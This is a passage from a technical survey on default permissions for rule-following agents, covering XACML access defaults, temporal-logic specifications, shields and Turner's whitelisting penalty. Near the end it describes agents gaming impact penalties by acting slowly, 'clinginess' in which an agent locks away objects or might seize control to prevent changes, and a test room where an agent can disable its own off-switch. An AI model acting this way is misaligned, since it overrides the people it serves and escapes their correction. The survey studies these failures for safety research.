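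SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly. This is good evidence that the program translates simple English into norms and applies its rules as intended. It is weaker evidence about the default, because every dialogue includes two norms and every user has stated at least one. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the score does not show whether real users would want the same refusals. They acknowledge that they tested only one kind of action and no real conversations, and they are collecting real ones.

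### Deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny

Companies face the same choice when someone requests a file that no access policy mentions. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard published by the industry body OASIS, defines a language for writing such policies. A rule in this language can return "Permit", "Deny", "NotApplicable" if the rule does not concern the request, or "Indeterminate" if an error occurred, such as a division by zero. A combining algorithm then turns the results of several rules into one decision.

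Two of these algorithms act as defaults. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, and Deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does, and Permit otherwise.

| Results of the individual rules | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|
| Only Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Only Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Only NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |
| Only Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |
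| Both Permit and Deny | Permit | Deny |

Permit-unless-deny and deny-unless-permit both treat a rule that produces an error as if it didn't exist. If a rule against opening payroll files fails, permit-unless-deny allows the request. Under deny-unless-permit, an error in a permission locks out someone who should have access.

The last row differs from the approach of Olson and colleagues, in which prohibitions usually win under either default. Under deny-unless-permit, a single Permit overrides any number of Denies, so a rule that returns Deny has no effect. A hospital that lets doctors read patient records, except those of their own relatives, cannot add the exception as a separate Deny rule. It must write the exception into the permission's condition or first combine the two rules with a different algorithm.

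OASIS considers both algorithms particularly useful at the top level of a policy, where they guarantee a definite answer. Lower down, they can make a missing rule indistinguishable from a prohibition. Suppose a hospital's pharmacy policy applies to all requests, uses deny-unless-permit, and has no rule about billing records. It returns Deny for those records, even though nobody considered them when writing it. If the hospital's overall policy lets any Deny override a Permit, the pharmacy policy will block the billing department from those records.

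A company can also set a default in the program that enforces decisions. The standard does not define what a basic enforcement program does when the decision is NotApplicable or Indeterminate. A deny-biased program refuses access in both cases, and a permit-biased program grants it. The bias can also override an explicit decision. If a policy attaches a duty to a Deny, such as logging the attempt, a permit-biased program may deny access only if it can carry out that duty. If the log is broken, the program would grant access.

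A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps both algorithms, and OASIS's draft *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) provides its XML format. The ACAL draft also explains that vendors give many computing products a permissive default, with the maximum possible privilege, so that they work in as many settings as possible, leaving each customer to restrict them.

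### Two learning agents

A default determines how far norms constrain the policy that an agent learns by trial and error. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added a theorem prover to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. Before each move, this normative supervisor removes any available action that it can prove the norms forbid. The agent then chooses the remaining action that its learned policy rates highest.

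*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) gives its supervisor a permissive default. An action stays available if the prover can derive neither a duty nor a prohibition about it. The paper calls such actions weakly permitted and uses strong permission only for exceptions to prohibitions. If the prover returns an incomplete set of conclusions, the supervisor treats no action as compliant and looks for the least bad one, unlike the XACML algorithms, which treat a failure as the absence of a norm.

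In the main tests, Pac-Man was not allowed to eat ghosts, which normally earn 200 points each. Over 1,000 games without the supervisor, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate an average of 1.74 per game and won 90.9 percent of its games. With the supervisor, it ate 0.043 per game and won 90.7 percent. Most of the remaining violations happened when ghosts had trapped Pac-Man and every available move was forbidden, so these were not failures of the default.

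In a preliminary run of 100 games with a variant that forbade eating only the blue ghost, Pac-Man still ate one blue ghost, and the game records showed how this could happen without breaking any norm. Ghosts become edible when Pac-Man eats a power pellet. If Pac-Man and the ghost enter the pellet's cell together, the ghost becomes edible after Pac-Man has moved but before the game determines which of them eats the other. The ghost is not yet edible when Pac-Man chooses the move, so the prover finds no prohibition and the supervisor allows it.

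The researchers closed this gap by adding a norm against entering such cells when a ghost is near. Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, though its wins fell from 94 to 87. In later runs of 1,000 games with a better-trained agent, it ate no blue ghosts even without the extra norm. The permissive default still allowed the dangerous move, but the researchers think the additional training kept Pac-Man out of such situations.

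Scheutz and Little chose the opposite default in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent watches others who follow the norms and records what they do in each state. It treats every action it has not seen as forbidden, unless it receives an instruction or evidence to the contrary. It treats an action it has seen as obligatory if that was the only one it saw in that state, and as permitted if it saw several. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that these may not be the real norms, since demonstrators may avoid an action merely because it is slow.

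A test of the method used a simulated supermarket, where the agent had to find the shopping baskets. The floor has 437 cells, of which 88 are inaccessible or already at the goal. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent learned a single obligatory action for 278 of the other 349 cells, about 80 percent. With so few choices left, it completed the task almost every time from the start of training. An agent without these constraints took about 1,500 training episodes to become similarly reliable.

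The restrictive default also prevented violations while the agent was learning. Early in training, an unconstrained agent learning a full shopping trip sometimes committed more than 50 violations per episode, such as colliding with shelves. The constrained agent committed none, but this is guaranteed only if the demonstrations are free of violations and actions always have the intended effect.

If an action misfires, the agent may land in a state it has never seen anyone enter. It then has no permitted actions, and it treats the state itself as forbidden without knowing how to leave. Scheutz and Little suggest it could try actions until it reaches a familiar state, which would mean switching to a permissive default in the situations it knows least about. They also consider giving it more general obligations, such as paying before leaving the store, or letting it consult a foundation model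 about whether the state breaks a norm and how to leave it.

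## Why temporal-logic tasks permit what they do not mention

Someone wrote a default into each program in the previous section. Designers who state tasks in linear temporal logic (LTL) rarely do this, because LTL formulas are already permissive by default. Amir Pnueli introduced the logic to computer science in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and researchers now also use it to specify what robots and learning agents should do over time.

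### Always, eventually and until

A designer first chooses a finite set of atomic propositions, which are basic yes-or-no facts such as "the box is at the goal". A labelling function then maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions true in it. As the agent moves from state to state, it produces a trace *b*₀, *b*₁, *b*₂, …, where *bᵢ* is the set of propositions true at step *i*. Traces are infinite, so if a run ends, we can repeat its last set forever.

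Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build every formula from six forms:

φ ::= ⊤ | *p* | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here *p* is any atomic proposition, ⊤ is always true, and "not" and "and" have their usual meanings. The other two operators concern later steps:

- X φ ("next φ") holds at step *i* if φ holds at step *i* + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at step *i* if ψ holds at some step *j* ≥ *i* and φ holds at every step from *i* up to, but not including, *j*.

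F φ ("eventually φ") stands for ⊤ U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. If *goal* means that the box is at the goal and *broken* means that the vase is broken, then F *goal* states the delivery task and G ¬*broken* protects the vase forever. The formula ¬*broken* U *goal* requires delivery but protects the vase only until the box arrives.

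### Traces that agree on a formula's facts

The permissive default follows from a short proof. If two traces agree at every step on each atomic proposition in a formula, then at every step the formula holds in both traces or in neither, even if the traces differ on other facts.

The proof is by induction on the length of the formula. The shortest formulas are ⊤, which holds everywhere, and a single proposition *p*, on which the traces agree by assumption. For a longer formula, we assume that the claim already holds for its parts:

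- If the traces agree on φ and on ψ at every step, they also agree on ¬φ and on φ ∧ ψ.
- Whether X φ holds at step *i* depends only on whether φ holds at step *i* + 1, where the traces agree.
- If φ U ψ holds at step *i* of one trace, then ψ holds at some later or equal step *j*, and φ holds at each step before *j*. The other trace agrees on all of this, so the same *j* works there.

Since F and G are abbreviations, they need no cases of their own.

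Any trace that satisfies F *goal* therefore still satisfies it if we change the vase from whole to broken at any steps. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build this into their definitions. Before they evaluate a formula on a trace, they remove every component that the designer does not want to reason about.

Every trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, so an LTL specification has no gaps of the kind that Alchourrón and Bulygin found in legal codes. Whether a trace satisfies the formula never depends on facts the formula omits. F *goal* does not mention the vase, so breaking it is only weakly permitted.

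The environment's dynamics can still constrain a fact that the formula omits. If the vase breaks only when the robot enters its cell, and the formula keeps the robot out of that cell because the floor there is wet, the vase is safe by coincidence. If the only path to the goal goes through the vase's cell, the robot must break the vase to satisfy F *goal*. Both results depend on which traces the environment can produce, so a change in the room's layout can reverse them.

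### From the formula to a policy

Before a learning algorithm uses a formula, a tool usually translates it into an automaton, which has a finite number of states and moves between them according to the facts that hold at each step. A reward machine is an automaton that also determines the agent's reward.

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee in an office building. The events the robot can detect include reaching the coffee, the mail, the office and any of several decorations, which break if it steps on them. The reward machine stays in its first state until the robot reaches the coffee or a decoration. Reaching the coffee moves the machine to a second state, where delivering the coffee to the office ends the task with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

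The mail is a detectable event, but this machine has no transition for it, so picking up the mail leaves the machine in the same state. If the designer had left out the transitions for decorations, breaking one would have had no effect on the machine either. The robot could then have broken every decoration on its way and still earned the full reward.

The next step is to combine the machine with the Markov decision process. Each state of this product is a pair (*s*, *u*), where *s* is the state of the environment and *u* is the state of the machine. When the agent acts, *s* changes according to the environment's transition probabilities, and *u* changes according to the labels of what just happened. The agent then learns a policy that picks an action for each pair.

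In the delivery task, the vase's condition is part of *s*, so a policy could take it into account. But neither the machine's transitions nor the reward depends on it. As long as a broken vase does not get in the robot's way, two pairs that differ only in the vase's condition have the same optimal value, so an agent that maximizes reward gains no reward by protecting the vase.

Omitting a way to reach the goal, however, restricts the agent. Some designers generate a reward machine from a single plan, so events outside that plan leave the machine's state unchanged even if they would have helped. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina et al. (2024) instead generated a machine from all the plans for a goal. In one test, an agent in a Minecraft-like world had to obtain gold or a gem and lost a point for each step until it did. On one map, the agent whose machine covered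 every plan finished in 60 steps. An agent limited to reaching the gold by a rope bridge needed 63, and one limited to an iron bridge had not learned to finish after 10 million training steps.

The broader machine slowed learning, and it covers only plans that the designer's model of the world can express. If the model leaves out grass, the machine gives no credit for gathering grass to make a rope bridge. One reward machine can thus be permissive about side effects but restrictive about methods.

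### A vase, then a lamp

The earlier vase example fits into a room five cells wide and three deep. The robot starts with the box in the bottom-left corner, the goal is the bottom-right corner, and the vase stands in the middle of the bottom row. The robot moves one cell per step, loses a point for each step until delivery, and breaks anything in a cell it enters. The four-step route through the vase follows the bottom row, and the six-step detour goes up to the middle row, across and back down.

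On the straight route, *broken* is true from step 2 and *goal* from step 4. On the detour, *broken* is never true and *goal* is true from step 6. Both traces satisfy F *goal*, so the formula does not rank one above the other. As before, the robot takes the straight route because of the step cost, and breaks the vase. Lowering the step cost would not help, because any positive cost favors the shorter route. With no step cost and no discounting of later rewards, the two routes would tie, and whether the vase survived would depend on how the algorithm breaks ties.

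The designer can repair the specification by adding G ¬*broken*. Now the straight route violates the formula at step 2, and the robot takes the detour.

Then someone puts a lamp in the middle cell of the middle row. The detour still takes six steps, but it now knocks the lamp over. A route along the top row would avoid both objects but take eight steps. The detour's trace agrees with its old trace on *goal* and *broken*, the only propositions in the formula, so by the agreement proof it still satisfies the specification. The detour is also still shorter than the top-row route, so the robot takes it.

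| Specification | Bottom row, breaks the vase | Middle row, breaks the lamp | Top row, breaks nothing | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F *goal* | Satisfied, −4 | Satisfied, −6 | Satisfied, −8 | Bottom row |
| F *goal* ∧ G ¬*broken* | Violated | Satisfied, −6 | Satisfied, −8 | Middle row |
| F *goal* ∧ G ¬*broken* ∧ G ¬*lamp broken* | Violated | Violated | Satisfied, −8 | Top row |

### Supervisors that disable as little as possible

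In control engineering, this permissiveness is a deliberate goal. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for systems such as production lines, where events happen one at a time. A supervisor observes the events and prevents some of them. Cao and Ying point out in *Supervisory Control of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* that a supervisor can disable only controllable events. For example, starting a machine is controllable, while a breakdown is not.

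A set of event sequences is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. The sequences that satisfy a specification may not form a controllable set, because a breakdown at the wrong moment could violate the specification. The supervisor must then enforce a smaller set that is controllable, and Ramadge and Wonham showed that a largest such set always exists.

Any union of controllable sets is controllable. A partial sequence that occurs in the union must occur in at least one of the sets. An uncontrollable event cannot lead out of that set, so it cannot lead out of the union either. The union of all controllable sets that satisfy the specification is therefore controllable, and it contains every other such set. A maximally permissive supervisor enforces this union, disabling an event only if the event would lead out of it. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024)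 extends the union argument to supervisors that can also force events to happen.

A largest set may not exist if the supervisor cannot observe every event. Komenda and Lin (2019), in *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, note that there may then be several maximal solutions. For example, suppose a robot arm can swing out over a track, and a cart must not pass once it has. A supervisor with no sensor on the arm can either let the arm swing and hold the cart back, or hold the arm until the cart has passed. Each solution allows something that the other forbids, and allowing both could cause a collision, so the rule of forbidding as little as possible does not determine which to choose.

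### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues applied a similar idea to learning agents with what they called a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions during and after learning. It enforces a safety formula, which is one that any violating trace breaks within a finite number of steps. G ¬*broken* is a safety formula, but F *goal* is not, because after any finite number of steps the box might still arrive.

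The designer also supplies a simplified model of the environment. The shield's construction treats the situation as a game in which the environment picks the next observation, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the formula is ever violated:

1. Start with all the states in which no violation has occurred.
2. Remove each state where the environment can choose an observation after which every action leads outside the remaining set.
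3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove. What remains is the winning region, the states from which the agent can stay safe forever.
4. In each state of the winning region, allow every action that leads back into the region.

The repeated removal lets the shield act before a violation is near. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-liter water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, up to 1 liter flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 liters, up to 6 more could flow in and fill the tank before it could close. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 liters. It also makes sure the valve opens when the water gets too low.

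Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the simplified model and everything observed so far. In that environment, taking the action creates some probability of a violation, whatever the agent does next. The shield allows every other action. In the vase room, a shield for G ¬*broken* blocks only the move into the vase's cell and lets the robot enter the lamp's cell.

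Leaving facts out also saves computation. The computation needed to build the shield does not depend on parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the formula, and Alshiekh and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier methods. In the water-tank example, the agent is meant to save energy, but the shield does not need to represent the heater's energy use.

### Recent shields

Researchers still build shields for safety games in this way, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains. Recent work has mostly reduced what the designer has to know. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for example, use samples to estimate a range for each of the environment's transition probabilities, then build the shield against the worst case within those ranges.

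They tested the method on two versions of each of three environments, including Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Their shields met the required probability of safety throughout, whereas a shield based on single best estimates often fell below it when samples were few. Because their shields were more cautious, agents earned less reward when the ranges were wide. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield.

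Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that their shield admits all safe policies and no others, where "safe" means satisfying the formula with the required probability. If the formula doesn't mention the lamp, a policy that knocks it over on every run can count as safe, and a shield with this guarantee must then admit it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that adds shields to standard training programs. For each action, it computes the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent could achieve after taking it. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds a threshold set by the user. If every action exceeds the threshold, it allows the least risky ones.

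In one test, an agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 percent chance of slipping toward one side. Shielded agents with thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent learned quickly and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. The library builds each shield from a model that keeps only the features relevant to the formula. It must still list every state of that model, which limits it to small environments.

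Two 2025 papers extend shields in other directions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* covers agents that see only part of their environment, so the winning region consists of beliefs about where the agent might be. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, the shield can protect "eventually" requirements as well as "always" requirements, because it also blocks actions that could trap the agent in a loop where it never reaches one of its goals.

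*Safety Through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) avoids the game because its computation grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Users instead describe the actions that are unsafe or cannot be part of an optimal solution, and the shield blocks them. Any action not known to fit these descriptions counts as permissible, so the permissive default is explicit. The method assumes a deterministic environment. The descriptions don't have to cover every failure, because the agent is expected to generalize from those they do cover.

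These methods make it more certain that an agent will satisfy its formula, or make the formula easier to enforce. None of them would protect the lamp in the example unless the designer mentioned it in the formula.

### Writing a whitelist as a formula

LTL can also express a restrictive default. If the robot may only push, turn or wait, the designer can write

G (*push* ∨ *turn* ∨ *wait*)

where ∨ means "or". This requires propositions about actions, while LTL formulas for learning agents usually mention only facts about states. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, solve this by adding the agent's action to the set of facts at each step.

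Describing an action through its effects is less reliable. In a formula for a merchant traveling through a forest, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni's *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes cutting wood as being at a tree now and at a piece of wood in the next step. A rule against cutting would also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighboring cell where wood already lay.

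The length of the action formula depends only on the number of permitted actions. A new ability stays forbidden, because a step that uses only that ability makes none of the listed propositions true. This works as long as the robot does one thing at a time. A robot with a second arm could push the box with one arm and knock over the lamp with the other. *Push* would still be true, so to prevent this, the designer would have to mention the second arm's actions too.

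A whitelist of changes needs a different formula. For every fact *p* that is not on the list, the designer adds

(*p* → G *p*) ∧ (¬*p* → G ¬*p*)

where → means "if … then". Since the formula applies at step 0, it requires *p* to keep its initial value forever. This version grows with the number of facts that are not on the list. A room with 40 objects, each with five yes-or-no properties, has 200 facts. If only the box's position may change, and one of those facts records it, the specification needs 199 of these clauses.

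If the designer knows each fact's initial value, a clause shortens to G *p* or G ¬*p*, and the automaton only has to record whether anything has changed. If the same automaton must work for any initial values, it has to store them. With 20 unlisted facts, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or more than a million.

The whitelist also removes the simplification that makes shields practical. Pranger and Könighofer's method can discard every feature irrelevant to the formula, but when the formula mentions every fact, they are all relevant. A shield for the vase alone needs to track one object's condition, while a shield for the whole room may have to track every combination of 200 facts. Designers may therefore choose a permissive default because it is feasible to enforce.

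The formula can also be too strict, since it forbids the robot from lifting the vase, passing, and putting it back. Replacing G with F G ("eventually always") would allow temporary changes, as long as the fact eventually returns to its initial value and stays there. Changes the robot didn't cause also violate the formula. If a person in the room can switch the lamp on, and "the lamp is on" is an unlisted fact, the person can violate the specification whatever the robot does. The winning region is then empty, so no shield exists. Methods that penalize unlisted changes have a similar problem.

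Finally, a whitelist of changes, like the closure principle, covers only what the vocabulary can express. If no atomic proposition refers to the new lamp, then by the agreement proof no whitelist, however long, can constrain it.

### Why there is no operator for strong permission

A designer cannot use LTL to record that the robot is expressly allowed to break the vase. The meaning of a formula is the set of traces that satisfy it, so adding a formula to a specification can only rule traces out. A permission rules nothing out, because the robot complies with it whether or not it breaks the vase. A formula for the permission would therefore be satisfied by every trace, which makes it equivalent to ⊤. F *broken* does not express the permission, because it requires the robot to break the vase.

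A logic that compares several possible runs can express that the vase breaks in at least one of them. But this describes a possible outcome, which the designer may never have agreed to.

Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni prove that, for a related reason, LTL has no operator for obligation. Suppose it had one, and a trace satisfied the resulting formula O exactly when it complied with the obligation. Then ¬O would mean that the obligation is absent, which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so every trace would satisfy ¬O. Any trace that complied with the obligation would therefore satisfy both O and ¬O, a contradiction. LTL can still describe the traces that comply with an obligation. For example, the traces that comply with "*p* is obligatory when *q*" are those that satisfy G (*q* → *p*).

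Strong permissions can enter such a formula only as exceptions to a rule. In one version of the merchant game, picking up wood is forbidden, but the merchant may do so if it isn't already carrying any. The resulting formula contains no separate permission and forbids only picking up wood while carrying wood.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use rewards to express a similar exception. The merchant loses 100 points for cutting wood but gains 100 points for cutting it while carrying none, which cancels the penalty. In their test, the merchant cut wood exactly once. But the permission works only with the penalty. If a designer later removed the prohibition and forgot to remove the exception, the merchant would gain 100 points for doing something that was merely allowed.

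In a system with strong permissions, an explicit permission to break the vase would conflict with a later rule against damaging household objects, and someone would have to choose between them. In an LTL specification, the later rule just excludes more traces. The robot will go around the vase, and the specification will contain no record that anyone had decided to allow breaking it.

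## Penalizing every change that is not on a whitelist

The whitelist formula in the previous section treats any unlisted change as a violation, however useful the change is. A reward can apply the same restrictive default less rigidly by penalizing each unlisted change, so that the agent can still make the change when the value of the task outweighs the penalty. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed such a penalty in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018) and called it whitelisting. The aim was to "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else".

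### From objects to a penalty

The entries on Turner's whitelist are changes in what an object is, such as an egg becoming an omelette. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Watch examples of acceptable behavior, such as videos, and record every change of class that an object undergoes in them. These changes form the whitelist.
2. Divide the agent's surroundings into separate objects.
3. For each object, estimate the probability that it belongs to each known class, such as "vase", "shards" or "chair".
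4. After the agent acts, estimate these probabilities again.
5. Subtract a penalty in proportion to the probability that has moved from one class to another along a change that is not on the whitelist.

The agent then learns from a modified reward:

R̄(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − Penalty_W(*s*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the state before action *a*, *s*′ is the state after it, R is the task reward and W is the whitelist. Since only the reward changes, a designer can combine the whitelist with many existing learning algorithms.

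Suppose the box-moving robot assigns the object in its path a probability of 0.8 of being a vase and 0.2 of being shards. After the robot walks through it, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, so 0.7 has moved from "vase" to "shards". If the penalty for a complete unlisted change is 10 points, the robot loses 7, which is more than the 2 points it saves by taking the shortcut. With more than two classes, the probabilities alone don't determine which class changed into which. If "vase" and "chair" each lose 0.2 while "shards" and "firewood" each gain 0.2, the program needs a rule for matching losses to gains, such as dividing each loss among the classes that gained, in proportion to their gains.

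The whitelist also lets the designer directly exempt changes that the task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that breaks a vase to save time with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but only the second is necessary. The paper's method penalizes both and relies on the reward for the omelette to outweigh the penalty. With a whitelist, the designer can list the change from egg to omelette and leave out the change from vase to shards.

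### Directed changes and chains of changes

Each whitelist entry permits a change in one direction only. A designer can let the robot turn shards into a vase without letting it turn a vase into shards. Some other impact measures lack this asymmetry. For example, a measure based on the total distance that particles have moved would penalize mending a vase as much as breaking it.

Turner also describes the whitelist as transitive. If it allows logs to become planks and planks to become a table, the robot can turn logs into a table in two steps without a penalty. A commenter on the post objected that the robot may be unable to make the intermediate change, or that this route may be much slower than a direct change. The commenter suggested adding a direct entry wherever a chain of entries connects two classes, which a program can easily do. Turner replied that anyone who accepts both steps should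 also accept their combined result over time.

Chains can still produce permissions that nobody considered. Suppose one video shows a carpenter chopping up a broken chair for firewood, and another shows firewood burning to ash. If the program has only one class for chairs, the whitelist lets the robot burn any chair in the house.

Learning from examples also raises the question of how far to generalize. With five colors of tile, the whitelist needs 20 entries to allow any tile to be repainted any color, one for each ordered pair of colors, and the examples are unlikely to show all of them. The commenter asked how a program that filled in the missing pairs would avoid making the same inference about traffic lights, where permission to switch from red to green shouldn't imply permission to switch from green to red. Turner saw no good way to generalize in one case but not the other, and accepted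 that the painter might be penalized for using some harmless colors.

### Measuring distance to an allowed change

A second version of whitelisting could reduce that cost by doing without fixed classes. Each object becomes a point in a latent space, a kind of map that a neural network learns from data, on which similar objects should lie close together. The whitelist then contains the start and end points of the changes in the examples. For an observed change from *z*₁ to *z*₂, Turner suggests this penalty:

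Dissimilarity(*z*₁, *z*₂) = min [*d*(*z*₁, *z*_start) + *d*(*z*₂, *z*_end)]

The minimum is over all pairs (*z*_start, *z*_end) on the whitelist, and *d* is the straight-line distance. Turner compares these pairs to one-way wormholes. A change has no penalty if it starts exactly at an entrance and ends at the corresponding exit. The penalty grows as the start gets farther from the entrance or the end gets farther from the exit.

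Suppose the whitelist's only entry is the change from (0, 0) to (3, 0). A change from (0, 1) to (3, 1) gets a penalty of only 1 + 1 = 2 because it is similar to the permitted one. The reverse of the permitted change, from (3, 0) to (0, 0), gets a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, so the penalty in this version also depends on the direction of the change.

Taken literally, the formula penalizes small changes too heavily. If a scratch moves a vase from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), the penalty is 0 + 2.9 = 2.9, which is more than the penalty of 2 for the much larger change. A designer could fix this by using the direct distance between *z*₁ and *z*₂, here 0.1, whenever it is smaller. This assumes that a short distance on the map means a harmless change, but a hairline crack that makes a vase leak might also move it only slightly.

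### One hundred small rooms

Turner tested the version with fixed classes in 100 randomly generated gridworlds of up to five by five cells. Two agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Both earned reward for reaching a goal quickly, and this reward included no penalty for breaking objects. Only one agent also received the whitelist penalty.

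Turner simulated the object classifier instead of training one, drawing the probability it gave to an object's true class from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8, cut off at 0 and 1. Turner tested eight standard deviations from 0 to 0.175 and used a Bayesian method to help the agent distinguish real changes from noise.

The ordinary Q-learner reached the goal in every room but broke more than 80 objects at each noise setting, while the whitelisting agent broke almost none. At moderate noise, the whitelisting agent finished every room without side effects, but as the noise increased, it left up to about 10 of the 100 rooms unfinished. Noise can make an intact vase look as though it has changed, which may have led to penalties on harmless routes.

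These results show that the penalty can work when something else has already divided the room into objects and classified them. They don't show that a program could learn a suitable whitelist from videos, or that the latent-space version works. Three months later, Turner estimated that whitelisting would pass only one of seven newer test rooms, the one with a vase in the agent's way, unless someone adapted the list to each room. With a suitable list, Turner expected it to pass all but two. One is a version of the movable-box room from Leike and colleagues, where the penalty would miss a box being pushed into a corner because it would still be classified as a box. In the other, the agent can disable its own off-switch.

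### Changes that the object classes miss

The penalty applies only when an object's estimated class changes. A whitelist therefore depends on its classes just as closure over atoms depends on the list of basic actions. Turner gives several examples of harm that a whitelist would miss.

Suppose the whitelist doesn't allow a floor to become loose tiles. An agent that learns more about its surroundings may start to represent the floor as a set of separate tiles. Prying up the tiles then changes no object's class, so the agent can take the floor apart without a penalty. Turner had hoped to translate the whitelist whenever the agent's description of the world changed, but found it hard to prove that the translation would preserve the whitelist's meaning.

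Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive can destroy all its data, but the drive is still a hard drive. The whitelist does not account for information, and Turner did not see how to represent information sensibly, even in a latent space.

An agent can also avoid the penalty by acting slowly, because the algorithm reduces the penalty for a shift that is probably sensor noise. If the probability of "vase" falls by 0.7 in one step, something has clearly changed. If the same fall is spread evenly over 70 steps, it is 0.01 per step, which is less than the smallest nonzero noise setting in Turner's test. The problem disappears if the agent's observations contain no noise.

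The algorithm also needs to keep track of objects that the agent can't see. Otherwise an agent could start a vase rolling toward the edge of a table, turn away, and later treat the shards as a new object. Another gap is that the algorithm doesn't penalize moving an object, such as dropping a key down a well, if the object's class stays the same. When a commenter asked about objects that end up out of reach, Turner replied that the most harmful movements usually change a class too, as when an agent puts an unprotected person into space. Turner suggested leaving other movements to the task reward, which restores the permissive default for them.

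### Clinginess

The penalty covers every unlisted change the agent observes, including changes other people make, so the agent can reduce its penalty by preventing those changes. Turner named this tendency clinginess and called it "a gaping hole in the heart of impact measures". Amodei and colleagues had found the same fault in penalties based on distance from the initial state.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 10 points whenever a vase becomes shards. A second vase stands on a shelf, away from all the robot's routes, and a child playing nearby has a 50 percent chance of breaking it, so the robot expects to lose 5 points. If the robot locked the vase in a cupboard, it would lose only 3 points, for the three extra steps, because no object would change class. The robot therefore locks the vase away, and the vase's owner can no longer use it.

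Turner thought a well-chosen penalty, together with a nearly correct task reward, might avoid this behavior. In the example, a penalty between 2 and 6 points would work. Above 2 points, the robot takes the detour around the first vase, and below 6, it doesn't take the three steps needed to lock up the second. But if the cupboard is only one extra step away, no penalty works, because any penalty high enough to make the robot take the detour (above 2 points) also makes it lock up the second vase.

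Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered clinginess the proposal's most serious failure. Demski argued in reply to the post that adding a safeguard to an AI with good goals shouldn't give it bad ones. A whitelist does this, because it gives the AI a reason to limit everyone's effects on the world. A very capable AI might try to take control of everything within its reach to prevent unlisted changes.

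This objection matters because Turner intended the whitelist as a backup. Another commenter had pointed out that tasks such as making money or winning a war unavoidably have many side effects, and that an AI that could tell which were acceptable wouldn't need a whitelist. Turner agreed, but wanted protection in case designers were wrong about what their AI had learned. If Demski is right, adding the backup could make an AI with good goals dangerous.

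Demski also thought it was difficult to choose how far into the future the penalty should extend. If it covers only immediate effects, the agent has no reason to prevent every vase from falling over after it finishes. If it covers long-term effects, the agent may try to hold everything still, or to make the world look as though it had never done its task. It might cure a patient of a fatal disease and then kill them, because a survivor would cause many unlisted changes. Finally, a penalty on changes in belief can reward ignorance, because an agent that never looks at the vase never updates its beliefs about it. Turner had noticed this too, but considered it part of the wider problem of making agents want accurate beliefs.

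### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, suggested a way to reduce clinginess in a comment on Turner's post. The agent would be penalized for an unlisted change only if it caused the change and it wouldn't have happened by default. The agent would check this by simulating what happens when it does nothing, or by using a causal model. The post already described a similar adjustment, a quota for each kind of change. If three vases would have broken without the agent, the penalty would start with the fourth broken vase.

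The course of events with which the agent's effects are compared is the baseline. In the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent receives this reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

The first term is the task reward. In the second, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The paper uses two small rooms with conveyor belts to show how different baselines can give an agent different bad incentives.

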